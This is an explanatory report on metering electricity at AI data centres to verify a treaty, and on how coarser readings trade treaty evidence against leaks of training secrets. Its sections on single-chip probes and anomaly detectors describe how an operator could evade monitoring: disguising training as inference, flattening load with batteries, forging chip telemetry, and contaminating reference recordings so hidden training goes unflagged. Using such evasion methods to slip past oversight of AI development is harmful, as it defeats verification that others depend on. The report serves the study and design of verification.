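# Coarser power and energy data from AI data centres: what a treaty could still verify and what would stop leaking

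## Treaty questions, power meters and the secrets at stake

In AI governance, power monitoring means measuring the electricity that a data centre draws to check whether its owner is keeping to an agreement. Several research groups have proposed it for a future treaty on AI, because every computation uses energy and a meter on a cable does not depend on the owner's honesty. However, a detailed power record also contains information about how the owner builds its models. A treaty could therefore accept less detailed data, with readings averaged over longer periods or taken less often (temporal coarsening), or with many machines metered together (spatial coarsening). Both methods remove some of the evidence needed for verification as well as some of the secret information.

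Suppose two rival states have signed such a treaty, and one has declared that its data centre serves users, meaning that it runs a finished AI model to answer their questions. The other state suspects that the data centre is really training a new model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes why a power meter might settle the matter. In a large training job, the chips alternate about once a second between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power. A system that serves users keeps adding and dropping requests, so its power draw fluctuates without a regular rhythm. A meter on the site's supply that reads several times a second could detect the difference.

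But how quickly the power draw rises and falls depends on the size of the model, the amount of data in each training step, how engineers split the work among the chips, the network and the hardware. One number cannot determine all of these, though a rival who already knows the hardware would learn something about the rest. An honest operator also has reason to worry, because the meter keeps recording whatever training the treaty permits.

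### From the chip to the grid connection

Training produces a model by feeding it data, measuring its errors and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, many times over. Inference is the use of the finished model. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into three parts: a forward pass, which computes the model's output; a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error; and an optimiser update, which changes the weights. Inference has only the forward pass. When a training job runs on many chips, the chips must also combine their results in every step, and they draw less power while they do so. The resulting rhythm is called the training cadence.

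Both kinds of work run on accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic of AI. The experiments on power monitoring mostly use graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia. A server holds several accelerators, a rack holds a stack of servers, and a hall holds rows of racks. A site may have one or more halls.

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. An A100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2020, can do at most 312 trillion a second in a common 16-bit number format, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). At that speed, 10,000 A100s would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold above which a former United States executive order required developers to report a training run. Real jobs take longer because chips spend time waiting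 for data and for one another. The share of the theoretical peak that a job achieves is its utilisation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts utilisation anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software.

A meter can record power, which is the rate of electricity use at a given moment, or energy, which is the total used over a period. A site that draws a steady 10 megawatts uses 240 megawatt-hours in a day. The daily total would be the same if the power swung up and down every second around that average.

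Readings can be taken on the chip itself. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine counters already present on Nvidia GPUs, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed, and reads them once a second. (Telemetry means readings that equipment takes automatically.) Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamp a probe around the cables that feed a single accelerator and take ten million readings a second. Further out, a meter can sit on the unit that distributes power to a server or rack, on the supply of a whole hall, or where the site connects to the grid. Kimpson and colleagues think a realistic agreement would rarely put a probe on every chip. They expect meters at the rack or the facility input, taking around ten readings a second, because inspectors could add those to existing buildings and secure them against tampering.

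Coarser measurement would also cost less. Baker and colleagues write that a few standard electricity meters may be enough for an entire data centre, whereas precise readings from individual chips may require a redesigned server, with a sensor between each chip and its power supply. Measuring every chip would take millions of sensors. Measuring each rack instead would take far fewer, but the errors would be larger because each reading would include ordinary processors, network equipment and perhaps cooling, whose consumption the verifier would have to estimate and subtract.

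### Five questions for a treaty

In the verification literature, the operator (or prover) runs the data centre, and the verifier checks the operator's compliance without trusting it. A verifier might want to use power data to answer five questions.

1. Has the operator exceeded a compute cap? A cap limits the FLOP that a training run, or a site, may use. The verifier needs an amount. For scale, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. A cap on a single run is harder to check than a cap on a site, because a site meter adds up everything behind it, inference included.

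2. Is there an undeclared run at a declared site? Here the verifier needs to know the type of work, training or something else. The suspected data centre above is a case of this.

3. Does the work match the declaration? This also concerns the type of work, but more narrowly. The operator states what a chip is running, and the verifier has to establish that it runs that and nothing else, which is how Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, sets up the problem. An operator could declare one training run and carry out another.

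4. Is the operator keeping an agreed pause? The verifier needs a schedule: when the machines worked and when they stood idle. Baker and colleagues list halts on the development of a risky model among the rules that a treaty might contain, and they also suggest temporary pauses of whole computing clusters as a response to ambiguous evidence.

5. Is there undeclared capacity? The verifier needs a location, and preferably a size. Wasil and colleagues call this the problem of unauthorised data centres.

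The wording of a treaty can change what a verifier needs to learn from power data. If a pause stops all work in a hall, a record of when the power dropped provides much of the evidence needed. If the pause forbids training but lets the operator keep serving users, the hall stays busy, and a record of when it drew power helps only if the verifier can also recognise the type of work.

A verifier cannot meter a building it does not know about, so to find undeclared capacity it has to look for unexplained load on the grid. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 survey of enforcement mechanisms, estimates that 10,000 Nvidia H100-class chips draw about 10 megawatts. An electricity company would notice a load of that size, but other facilities draw as much, so the load alone does not identify a site as an AI data centre. The search also requires the company's cooperation, and the company's records do not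 cover electricity that a site generates for itself. The survey therefore treats power monitoring as a complement to satellite and aerial surveillance.

Other proposals begin by tracking the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that an international body keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret buildings. That seems right here, because power data can raise suspicion about an unknown site but can't confirm it.

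One reason to keep the questions apart, according to Baker and colleagues, is that an operator who wants to cheat will pick whichever violation the verifier is least likely to detect. The arrangement is therefore only about as strong as its weakest part. An excellent meter in a declared hall does little good if the operator leaves a second hall out of the declaration. They also point out that several violations, each too small to notice, could add up to a large one.

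### Power in the main verification proposals

The earliest of the three main proposals, by Wasil and colleagues, counts energy monitoring among "national technical means", the methods that one state can use without the other's permission. The state would obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices. It would estimate the FLOP completed at a data centre from the energy that reaches it, and use the rate of computation to judge whether the facility exceeds its permitted size. Wasil and colleagues cite the precedent of economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. They acknowledge that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations and that converting energy to FLOP needs more research.

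Scher and Thiergart give three example policy goals: locating AI chips, verifying that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and verifying that tests of a model are authentic. Power measurements are relevant to the second. In what they call compute accounting, a data centre would keep a register of what its chips do, the verifier would check it, and the data centre would then show that too few chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) are left over for a violation. They think sorting chip activity by outward measures such as power is "likely difficult" against a determined state, though perhaps feasible if the verifier gets temporary access to the code and can record what known work looks like.

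Kimpson distinguishes two ways to do the sorting that Scher and Thiergart discuss. The verifier can train a classifier on examples of permitted and prohibited work from its own chips and then apply it to the operator's, or it can record signatures of permitted work on the operator's hardware and later flag anything that departs from them. The signature method needs no examples of prohibited work, but it leaves open how stable a signature stays over time, how finely to define a workload and how often to investigate an alarm. Scher and Thiergart reached their sceptical judgement in 2024, before the experiments of 2026 tested both methods on single accelerators.

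Baker and colleagues go furthest into the practicalities. They describe six layers of verification, each meant to work largely independently of the others: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The sensor layer would serve compute accounting, in one of three ways:

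- The verifier counts active chip-hours and compares them with the hours that the declared work would need if the operator ran it efficiently. A large surplus suggests hidden work. This needs little more than knowing which chips were busy and when.
- The verifier estimates the number of operations from the measured power and compares it with the number that the operator declared. This needs good energy figures and a sound estimate of how many operations each joule bought, which depends on the workload.
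- The verifier compares the pattern of power over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. Of the three, this depends most on fine detail.

All of them depend on a separate check that the declared work took place, such as re-running random segments of it on computers that the verifier trusts. All of them also leave a margin of error, so the scheme suits what Baker and colleagues call large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months. Baker and colleagues concede that small deployments could fall within that margin and go undetected.

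They treat the choice of how finely to measure as a trade-off between precision and the number and sophistication of the devices. They address confidentiality separately, through rules on who may handle the readings. Measuring more coarsely would itself provide some of that protection.

### What counts as a leak

All three proposals make some provision for secrecy. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to verify that no unauthorised run is under way, but not enough to see exactly what the machines are doing. Scher and Thiergart would re-run declared work in a data centre that all parties trust to keep it secret. Baker and colleagues observe that past arms control verification had to avoid leaks that created serious security risks and, to a lesser extent, leaks of trade secrets. They define a leak as any unauthorised access, public or not, and treat narrow access solely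 to verify compliance as authorised.

Leakage here means whatever the verifier or a rival learns beyond the answer to the treaty question, so the same figure can be a leak under one treaty and not under another. A meter that reveals the total computation of each run leaks nothing if the parties have agreed to report that total. If they have agreed only on a cap, the exact figure is a leak, because the verifier needs to know only whether the total exceeds the cap.

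Five kinds of detail are at stake. Model architecture is the design of the network, including the number and type of its layers. Training step time is the duration of one round of computing and exchanging results, which appears directly as the cadence. A run schedule records when training starts, stops and resumes. Utilisation indicates how well the engineers use their hardware. Total compute is the amount of arithmetic that went into a run, which measures its scale.

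Published attacks have recovered network architectures from the magnetic field of a GPU and from the traffic on its memory connections, as Kimpson and colleagues recount in their paper on covert compute. Gargiulo and Kulp cite other attacks that extracted weights, and one that reconstructed users' text from a mixture-of-experts model by observing which parts of it became active. A model of this type sends each piece of its input to a few specialised parts. These attacks mostly exploit signals that carry much more information than a building's power draw, and they leave open how much a meter for a whole hall reveals.

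Rahman and Tajdari, who propose chip counters, point out that their counters involve no access to code, weights or training data. This is correct about what the counters read, but an analyst may be able to infer more from the readings. In some of the attacks that Kimpson and colleagues list, one program used power and energy counters to work out the design of a model that another program was running on the same machine.

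The risk of a leak also depends on who receives the readings. Under a bilateral treaty, like the one Scher and Thiergart imagine between the United States and China, the verifier is the rival, so the rival immediately gets anything the raw data contains. An international agency could act as an intermediary, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material, but the operator would then have to trust the agency's staff and security.

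### Who controls the meter and who controls the load

Most work on power meters outside the chip shares a threat model, or set of assumptions about what each side can do. The verifier installs and owns the meter and chooses its specification. The operator controls everything behind it: which jobs run and when, what other equipment shares the supply, and the supply path itself, including any batteries between the meter and the chips. In Kimpson and colleagues' version, the operator also knows the detection method and its alarm threshold. The operator cannot tamper with the meter or forge its readings.

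The paper's model includes three types of operator. A compliant operator runs only the inference it declared. A benign one trains without caring whether the meter detects it. A concealing one trains and reshapes its work to escape detection, which may take extra time or computing power. A high detection rate against benign operators is weak evidence of how well the method would catch concealing ones. The model leaves out some cases, including an energy store large enough to flatten the load entirely, which would erase every signature of this kind.

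For questions of amount, the paper on covert compute also assumes that the declared computation really ran. A power meter alone cannot confirm this. It also cannot measure the settings that determine the number of operations per joule, such as the number format and the clock speed, all of which the operator chooses.

Chip counters do not fit the threat model because software under the operator's control reads them. An operator could report invented values, or replay an old recording while running different work. Gargiulo and Kulp regard this as the main vulnerability of such telemetry. Better analysis of the data cannot fix it, and the remedy would be a tamper-resistant path from the counter to the verifier.

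Even an external meter can be trusted only if all the power passes through it. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and could compare the readings with the cooling equipment and the heat that a building gives off. The operator has to worry that a sensor from a foreign government could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. The safeguards Baker and colleagues propose include simple, open designs that both sides examine, physical scans of the devices and limits on what they can transmit. Inspectors would read the logs only on site and under supervision, following IAEA practice.

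These safeguards restrict how readings are used after the meter has taken them. A slower meter, or one placed further from the chips, captures less information, so the operator risks less if a safeguard fails.

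## How slower readings remove detail

A power meter can be slow in three ways. It can average the power over a longer window, such as half a second, a minute or an hour. It can take readings less often and miss whatever happens between them. Or it can filter out fast oscillations before taking any reading. Each method removes different detail, and a treaty that calls only for "low-resolution" data does not specify which one to use.

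The example throughout is a training job that repeats its training step 0.9 times a second, or about once every 1.1 seconds. Kimpson and colleagues also use this rate to illustrate their simulated meter. They take their model of training power from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a simulation of how AI data centres disturb the grid, in which the demand drove an oscillation of about 1 Hz. In that model the power drops by about 30% while the chips exchange results, so a job that draws 10 megawatts (MW) at full power would swing by about 3 MW. A real swing has sharp edges, which add faster oscillations. The figures below include only the main oscillation and treat it as a smooth wave of 3 MW from peak to trough.

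### Averaging over a window

If each reading is the mean power over a window of τ seconds, an oscillation of f cycles per second keeps this fraction of its size:

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Averaging shrinks the oscillation because the high and low parts of the wave cancel. The fraction that remains depends on fτ, the number of cycles in one window. If the window holds a whole number of cycles, the cancellation is complete and the fraction is zero. Otherwise part of a cycle is left over, and it contributes less to the mean as the window gets longer. The fraction never exceeds 1/(πfτ).

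| Averaging window | Cycles in the window | Share of the swing that remains | What remains of 3 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.45 | about 70% | 2.1 MW |
| 1 second | 0.9 | about 11% | 0.33 MW |
| 60 seconds | 54 | at most 0.6% | at most 18 kW |
| 1 hour | 3,240 | at most 0.01% | at most 0.3 kW |

The last two rows give upper limits because a perfectly steady 0.9 Hz oscillation would complete a whole number of cycles in a minute or an hour and average out to zero. In real jobs the frequency drifts, because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested.

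Averaging also has no sharp cut-off frequency. Averaging over one second removes a fluctuation at exactly 1 Hz but leaves about 21% of one at 1.5 Hz, roughly twice the share it leaves at 0.9 Hz.

Averaging can shrink an oscillation without making it harder to detect. Grid engineers have studied this in phasor measurement units, instruments that typically report the state of the grid 30 or 60 times a second and average the electrical waveform over a short window for each report. In *Does Synchrophasor Attenuation Preclude Detection of High-Frequency Oscillations?*, Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2026) proved that this averaging doesn't impair a detector that examines one frequency at a time, unless the averaging removes that frequency completely. The oscillation and the background fluctuations at the same frequency shrink by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The researchers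 also simulated a window of a tenth of a second, which reduces an 8 Hz oscillation to about 23% of its original size. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the single-frequency detector still found the oscillation almost every time, while a detector that added up all the fluctuations between 1 and 15 Hz found it less than 20% of the time.

The proof covers only fluctuations that exist before the averaging. The meter adds its own errors afterwards, including rounding, and averaging does not reduce those. If a meter with a 12 MW range stores each reading in 12 bits, it has 4,096 levels about 3 kW apart. The 0.33 MW that remains after averaging over one second spans more than a hundred levels, so a competent analyst could probably still find it, whereas the 0.3 kW that might remain after averaging over an hour is about a tenth of one level.

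### Taking readings less often

A meter can correctly record an oscillation only if it takes more than two readings per cycle. This is the sampling limit, or Nyquist limit. To record the 0.9 Hz cadence at its true frequency, a meter needs more than 1.8 readings a second.

When readings are taken at a rate below the limit, the cadence still appears in the record but at a false frequency, an effect engineers call aliasing. With one reading a second, each reading falls nine-tenths of a cycle after the one before, which on a repeating wave looks the same as moving one-tenth of a cycle backwards. The readings therefore take ten seconds to run through the whole pattern, and the record shows an oscillation of 0.1 Hz. The apparent frequency is the distance from the true one to the nearest whole multiple of the sampling rate, here |0.9 − 1| = 0.1 Hz. If each reading is a snapshot rather than an average,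 the alias keeps the full 3 MW. Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Applicability and Limitation Analysis of PMU Data and Phasor Concept*, show aliasing on a simulated grid, where a 37.25 Hz oscillation read 30 times a second appeared at 7.25 Hz. They note that it has also occurred in a real event on the network of Dominion, an American utility.

Aliasing does destroy some of the evidence about which oscillation produced the pattern. *Locating Power System Oscillation Sources by Extracting Interharmonics from Synchrophasor Data* (2026) gives an example from the grid in which components at 15, 45 and 75 Hz all appear as a 15 Hz oscillation. In the training example, cadences of 0.9 and 1.1 Hz would both appear at 0.1 Hz. A treaty verifier could still detect a rhythm while the operator's step time stayed uncertain, but this uncertainty would give the operator little protection. Kimpson and colleagues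 assume that training cadences lie between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, and within that range only 0.9 and 1.1 Hz fit the alias. A rival would have two candidates left and might eliminate one with some knowledge of the hardware.

Aliasing can also produce a false alarm. *Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller* (2023) reports an experiment on a server whose power sensor took about 1,996 samples a second. When the researchers ran a load that switched on and off 1,995 times a second, the readings showed a slow oscillation at about 1.24 Hz, in the middle of the range for training cadences. They designed the load to cause this effect, and such a close match would rarely happen by accident. Still, a verifier with an unfiltered meter can't assume that every slow oscillation in the record matches a real one in the building's power use.

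Taking snapshots much less often does hide the rhythm. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, the length of each step varies at random by about a tenth, so after a minute (54 steps) the timing has typically slipped by most of a step. Snapshots taken once a minute would land at unpredictable points in the cycle, and no steady alias would form. But each snapshot would still record the job at either high or low power. At a site dominated by one job, a day's 1,440 snapshots are enough to estimate both power levels and, to within two or three percentage points, the share of time spent at each. That share indicates how long the chips wait for the network.

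Data from chip counters support this. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) tested estimates of GPU efficiency that use occasional snapshots of clock speed. With one snapshot every 30 seconds over 50 minutes, the sampling error stayed within 0.22 percentage points on an efficiency of about 55%.

### What a cap on the sampling rate leaves open

An anti-alias filter prevents aliasing by removing oscillations faster than half the sampling rate before the meter takes its readings. Without it, those oscillations would appear in the readings as slower ones. Averaging also reduces fast oscillations, but it lets some of them through.

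If a treaty limits the verifier to one reading a second and specifies nothing else, a meter that takes snapshots would comply, and its record would contain the whole 3 MW swing at 0.1 Hz. A meter that averages over each second would also comply, and would leave 0.33 MW at 0.1 Hz. A third meter, with a sharp filter at 0.5 Hz, would remove the cadence altogether. All three produce the same number of readings, so limiting the reading rate alone does not limit the leakage.

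The choice of filter also affects what the verifier can detect. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter with no anti-alias filter. At two readings a second, training cadences above 1 Hz appeared as lower frequencies, below 1 Hz, where their detector still found them. They calculate that a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the same range of cadences.

Specifying only the length of the averaging window would not work either, because the windows could overlap. If a meter reports a 60-second average ten times a second, two successive averages cover almost the same minute, and the difference between them depends only on the newest tenth of a second and the tenth that has just dropped out. An analyst who knows the power at the start, perhaps because the machines were idle, can work forwards and rebuild much of the fine record. Rounding and noise limit how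 much can be recovered, but a safer rule would forbid overlapping windows.

Running totals of energy can also reveal rapid changes in power if they are read often enough. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on Frontier, an American supercomputer. Frontier's accelerators report power as a running average over an undocumented window, but they also keep a cumulative count of energy that updates every millisecond. The researchers divided the change in this count by the time between readings, which gave them nearly instantaneous power instead of the running average. A treaty clause that allows "energy data only" would therefore offer little protection if the verifier could read the running total as often as it liked.

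McDaniel and colleagues also distinguish how often a sensor measures, how often the system publishes new values and how often a program reads them. These rates can differ widely. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), the researchers read an Nvidia power value every 50 milliseconds, but each value was an average over one second, so it could not resolve short bursts of work. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), Nvidia GPUs produce new values only about ten times a second even when they report instantaneous power, so reading faster returns the same number. A limit on how often inspectors may read a meter does not restrict what the meter stores between readings.

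A workable cap would therefore have to specify the filter, averaging window and rounding as well as the reporting rate. It would also have to forbid overlapping windows and specify whether anyone may read the meter's internal counters.

### What averaging preserves

Average power multiplied by the length of the window exactly equals the energy used in that window, however much the power varied within it. This matches the formula, which gives a fraction of 1 at a frequency of zero. Sixty one-minute totals add up to the total for the hour, so a verifier who only needs the energy used in a month loses nothing by receiving hourly averages instead of readings every second, apart from any error in the meter itself.

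Coarsening therefore affects questions about the type of work much more than questions about the amount. A verifier can get the total energy needed to check a compute cap from windows of any length, but still has to convert it to FLOP. Telling training from inference by cadence requires the short-term variation in power that a 60-second window removes.

Averaged power readings preserve total energy only if the averaging windows leave no gaps. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and found that the instantaneous power reading on the A100 and H100 is an average over 25 milliseconds, updated every 100 milliseconds, so it misses 75% of the time. When they ran a test load that rose and fell every 100 milliseconds on an A100, the energy calculated from the readings varied between trials with a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding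 short delays to shift the load relative to the sensor's windows reduced the standard deviation to below 5%.

Many accelerators have a hardware counter that adds up energy continuously, which is a better source than sampled power. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of how much energy training uses, relied on this counter in Nvidia's data-centre chips. Its fallback for chips without the counter was to sum sampled power, which it describes as less precise. For a treaty that needs to verify amounts of energy, a meter that integrates continuously and reports rarely is better than one that takes occasional snapshots, and it also reveals less about swings in power.

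A verifier checking an agreed pause in training wants to know when the power dropped. An hourly energy reading can place the drop to within much less than an hour, provided that the power before and after is known and steady. Suppose a site draws a steady 10 MW, stops training at some point during an hour and then draws a steady 2 MW. If the reading for that hour is 6 megawatt-hours, training stopped halfway through the hour. The same calculation also reveals the timing of every other interruption large enough to stand out.

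Farokhi (2019), in *A Fundamental Bound on Performance of Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring*, derived a limit on how accurately noisy readings of a household's total power can reveal when each appliance switched on, assuming that the analyst knows each appliance's pattern of use. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise and an unbiased estimate, the squared error cannot fall below a bound proportional to the variance of the noise. The bound also falls as more readings are taken while an appliance's power is rising or falling. Extra noise and fewer readings therefore both protect the timing, but the bound guarantees almost no protection when the noise is negligible.

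### Why processing cannot add information

A general theorem, the data-processing inequality, covers all of these operations. Let X be something that an analyst wants to know, Y the fine power record, and Z a coarser record calculated from Y alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In plain words, nobody can learn more from the processed record than the original contained. If X is the answer to a treaty question, coarsening can only reduce the evidence or leave it unchanged. If X is the operator's step time, coarsening can only reduce the leakage or leave it unchanged. The theorem holds against methods of analysis that nobody has invented yet, which matters when a rival may keep the data for years. It also holds whatever else the rival knows: background knowledge may make a coarse record more revealing, but never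 more revealing than the fine record would have been to the same rival.

The inequality allows evidence and leakage to shrink by different amounts. An hourly average preserves the evidence about total energy but removes nearly all trace of the cadence. Averaging cannot separate the evidence from the secret when both are the same feature, as when a verifier recognises training by a cadence that also reveals the step time.

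The theorem also doesn't rank two records when neither can be calculated from the other. For example, once-a-minute snapshots reveal more about the depth of the swings, while once-a-minute averages reveal more about the energy. The theorem limits what an ideal analyst could learn, and a given detector may fall short of that limit. Mishra and colleagues found that averaging can improve their cruder detector when the window suppresses the noise more than the oscillation. Averaging adds no information in that case, but it helps because the detector had made poor use of the original record.

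### How many bits a record can hold

A record cannot leak more bits of information than it contains. A probe that takes ten million readings a second, the rate Gargiulo and Kulp used on a single accelerator, produces about 14 trillion bits a day if each reading takes 16 bits. A meter that takes ten 12-bit readings a second produces about 10 million bits a day, and one that takes a single 12-bit reading an hour produces 288.

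The true leakage is lower, often much lower, since most readings can be predicted from earlier ones and much of the rest is noise. The ceiling is still informative for coarse readings, because nobody can extract a model's weights from 288 bits a day.

But the facts that matter most to a rival may take very few bits to record. Whether a site is training at all takes one bit. The total compute of a training run, given in steps of 10% between 10^24 and 10^28 FLOP, takes 7 bits, and the hour of the year in which the run began takes 14. The total compute and the starting hour would together fit into the space of two hourly readings, although an analyst would need a much longer record to establish them.

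Research on household electricity meters has reached a similar conclusion. *Smart Meter Privacy with Renewable Energy and an Energy Storage Device* (Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor, 2017) lists what an analyst may infer from a home's consumption, including when people are in, their working hours and possible illnesses. Each of these facts takes few bits to record. *Privacy-Aware Smart Metering* (2018) extends the concern to businesses, including data centres, whose electricity use may reveal their condition to competitors. It also notes that encryption doesn't solve the problem, because the party entitled to the data may be the one the customer fears, as it would be under a bilateral treaty.

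Coarser readings hide a household's short activities better than its long ones. *Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (2018) describes a study in which appliance detection became much worse once readings were further apart than about half the time the appliance stayed on. A training step lasts about a second and a large run lasts weeks or months, so hourly readings can hide the individual steps and still show when the run began and ended.

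## A current probe on a single accelerator

Gargiulo and Kulp collected the most detailed power data in the verification experiments. Their probe took ten million readings a second from one Nvidia H200, a data-centre accelerator, for five seconds at a time. The probe is a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that picks up the changing magnetic field around a cable. It needs no electrical contact with the machine and does not rely on the machine's software.

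The researchers made 930 of these recordings. Seventeen language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion weights each, ran inference and three kinds of training, with ten recordings of each task per model. The other 250 recordings cover 25 workloads outside AI, such as sorting, copying memory and sitting idle. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, using the shape of the signal but not its size. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

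Inference in these tests covered less than it does in a real service. Each model processed a batch of text in a forward pass, but none generated text word by word, as a chatbot does when it answers. This kept the comparison clean, since a model's training and inference recordings differed only in the task.

### The dip in each training step

The optimiser update is the most distinctive of the three phases of a training step. The chip does a great deal of arithmetic in the forward and backward passes. In the update, it fetches weights from memory, adjusts them and writes them back, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit how fast this happens. The arithmetic units are idle for much of that time, so the signal briefly weakens and a larger share of it is at low frequencies. This dip does not occur in inference, which has no optimiser update.

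These differences are slow compared with what the probe can measure. More than 98% of the signal's power lay below 20 kHz in every phase, and the phases differed most clearly below 200 Hz.

The dip also helps detect training that operators try to conceal. Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings in which one of four strategies disguised training as inference. They tested a classifier on each strategy after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three strategies, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that searches each recording for a single optimiser update raised that figure to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% in the four models whose speed the researchers report.

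All of this requires a recording that contains at least one update, as every training recording in the main set did. A job whose steps last longer than five seconds would need longer recordings.

### Thinning the record 256-fold

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested how many readings the classifier needs. They repeatedly halved the sampling rate of the 930 recordings, dropping the features that could no longer be calculated at the lower rate. The table gives the accuracy and macro-F1 at each rate. Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases with false alarms and gives the three types of work equal weight.

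| Readings per second | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9,766,000 | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 4,883,000 | 97.0% | 0.961 |
| 2,441,000 | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 1,221,000 | 95.8% | 0.944 |
| 610,000 | 96.8% | 0.959 |
| 305,000 | 96.1% | 0.948 |
| 153,000 | 94.9% | 0.930 |
| 76,000 | 92.1% | 0.901 |
| 38,000 | 94.6% | 0.928 |

The classifier got about 50 of the 930 recordings wrong at the slowest rate and about 32 at the full rate. It did better at 38,000 readings a second than at 76,000, so some of the variation is probably chance.

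Thinning the record to 38,000 readings a second changed little because the sampling limit at that rate is about 19 kHz, and nearly all of the signal's power lies below that. The test therefore shows that a verifier doesn't need ten million readings a second, but not that detection would survive losing the frequencies that carry most of the power.

The result may also depend on the analysis method. Kimpson reduced the same recordings to 200,000 readings a second, used a slightly different set of features and reached 91% accuracy, lower than in any row of the table.

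If a treaty capped single-chip probes at 38,000 readings a second, the verifier would lose little of its ability to recognise undisguised training. The effect on disguised training is less clear, because the thinning test used only the honest recordings. The extra rule for the hardest strategy distinguishes an optimiser update from a moment of idleness partly by the high-frequency noise of an idle chip, which includes a tone at 500 kHz. A record capped at that rate can't capture the tone at its true frequency. The rule might still work on the capped record, but Gargiulo and Kulp do not report testing this.

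They also didn't measure how much leakage the thinning removed. At 16 bits a reading, the thinned record still comes to about 53 billion bits a day, and in about a week it would exceed the size of the largest model in the study. A limit based on the record's size therefore can't rule out that the weights are in it, though this doesn't show that they are. Settling the question would take experiments on what an analyst can extract.

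### Checking a chip against its declared work

Kimpson tested the signature method on an H200, using the same type of probe at about 200,000 readings a second. The method learns only from recordings of permitted work, which in this test was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle.

The detector learns what these three look like and scores each new five-second window by how unusual it is. The alarm threshold is the score that 5% of windows exceed in a second set of recordings of permitted work. The detector was given no examples of training, but in 23.4 hours of data it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised by five different strategies.

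Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor, which raises an alarm when three of five successive windows exceed the threshold. One day's recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, so only the other 141 are evidence that hidden training triggers a new alarm.

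There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. With so little inference to go on, Kimpson can say with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate during inference is below about six an hour. At the observed rate, 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. One event is a weak basis for that estimate, but a treaty would need a far lower rate per chip, or a way of combining alarms from many chips before anybody investigates.

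An alarm is also less informative than one from a classifier, because it shows only that the chip did something outside the declaration, which could be training or a physics simulation. During undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Those alarms are correct if a treaty requires operators to declare everything, but if it bans only certain training runs, most alarms might have innocent causes.

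#### Why the reference recording matters

The method depends entirely on the recordings of permitted work, and Kimpson shows how it fails when they are incomplete. If idle time is missing from both sets, the monitor is in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip is idle. This makes the monitor useless, but the verifier will notice the failure.

The failure is worse when idle time is missing from the first set and present in the second. The detector has not been trained on idle windows, so it gives them very high scores. Those windows help set the threshold, which rises above both their scores and the scores of hidden training. In this test the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. A verifier who saw only its output could not have distinguished it from a monitor that was working well.

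A dishonest operator could cause a similar failure by training while the verifier makes the reference recordings. The detector then classifies training as normal, or its threshold rises enough to let training through. In some of Kimpson's tests, a few per cent of training in the reference was enough to cause this. The verifier therefore has to control what the chip does during the recording, which is harder than attaching a probe.

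One safeguard is to run known training from time to time and check whether the monitor flags it. The faulty monitor in the idle test flagged only 0.17% of training windows, while the working one flagged them all. But when the data used to set its threshold included a little training, another monitor still caught ordinary training almost every time and missed a disguised form completely. The test run therefore has to resemble the kind of concealment the verifier is worried about, which the verifier may not know.

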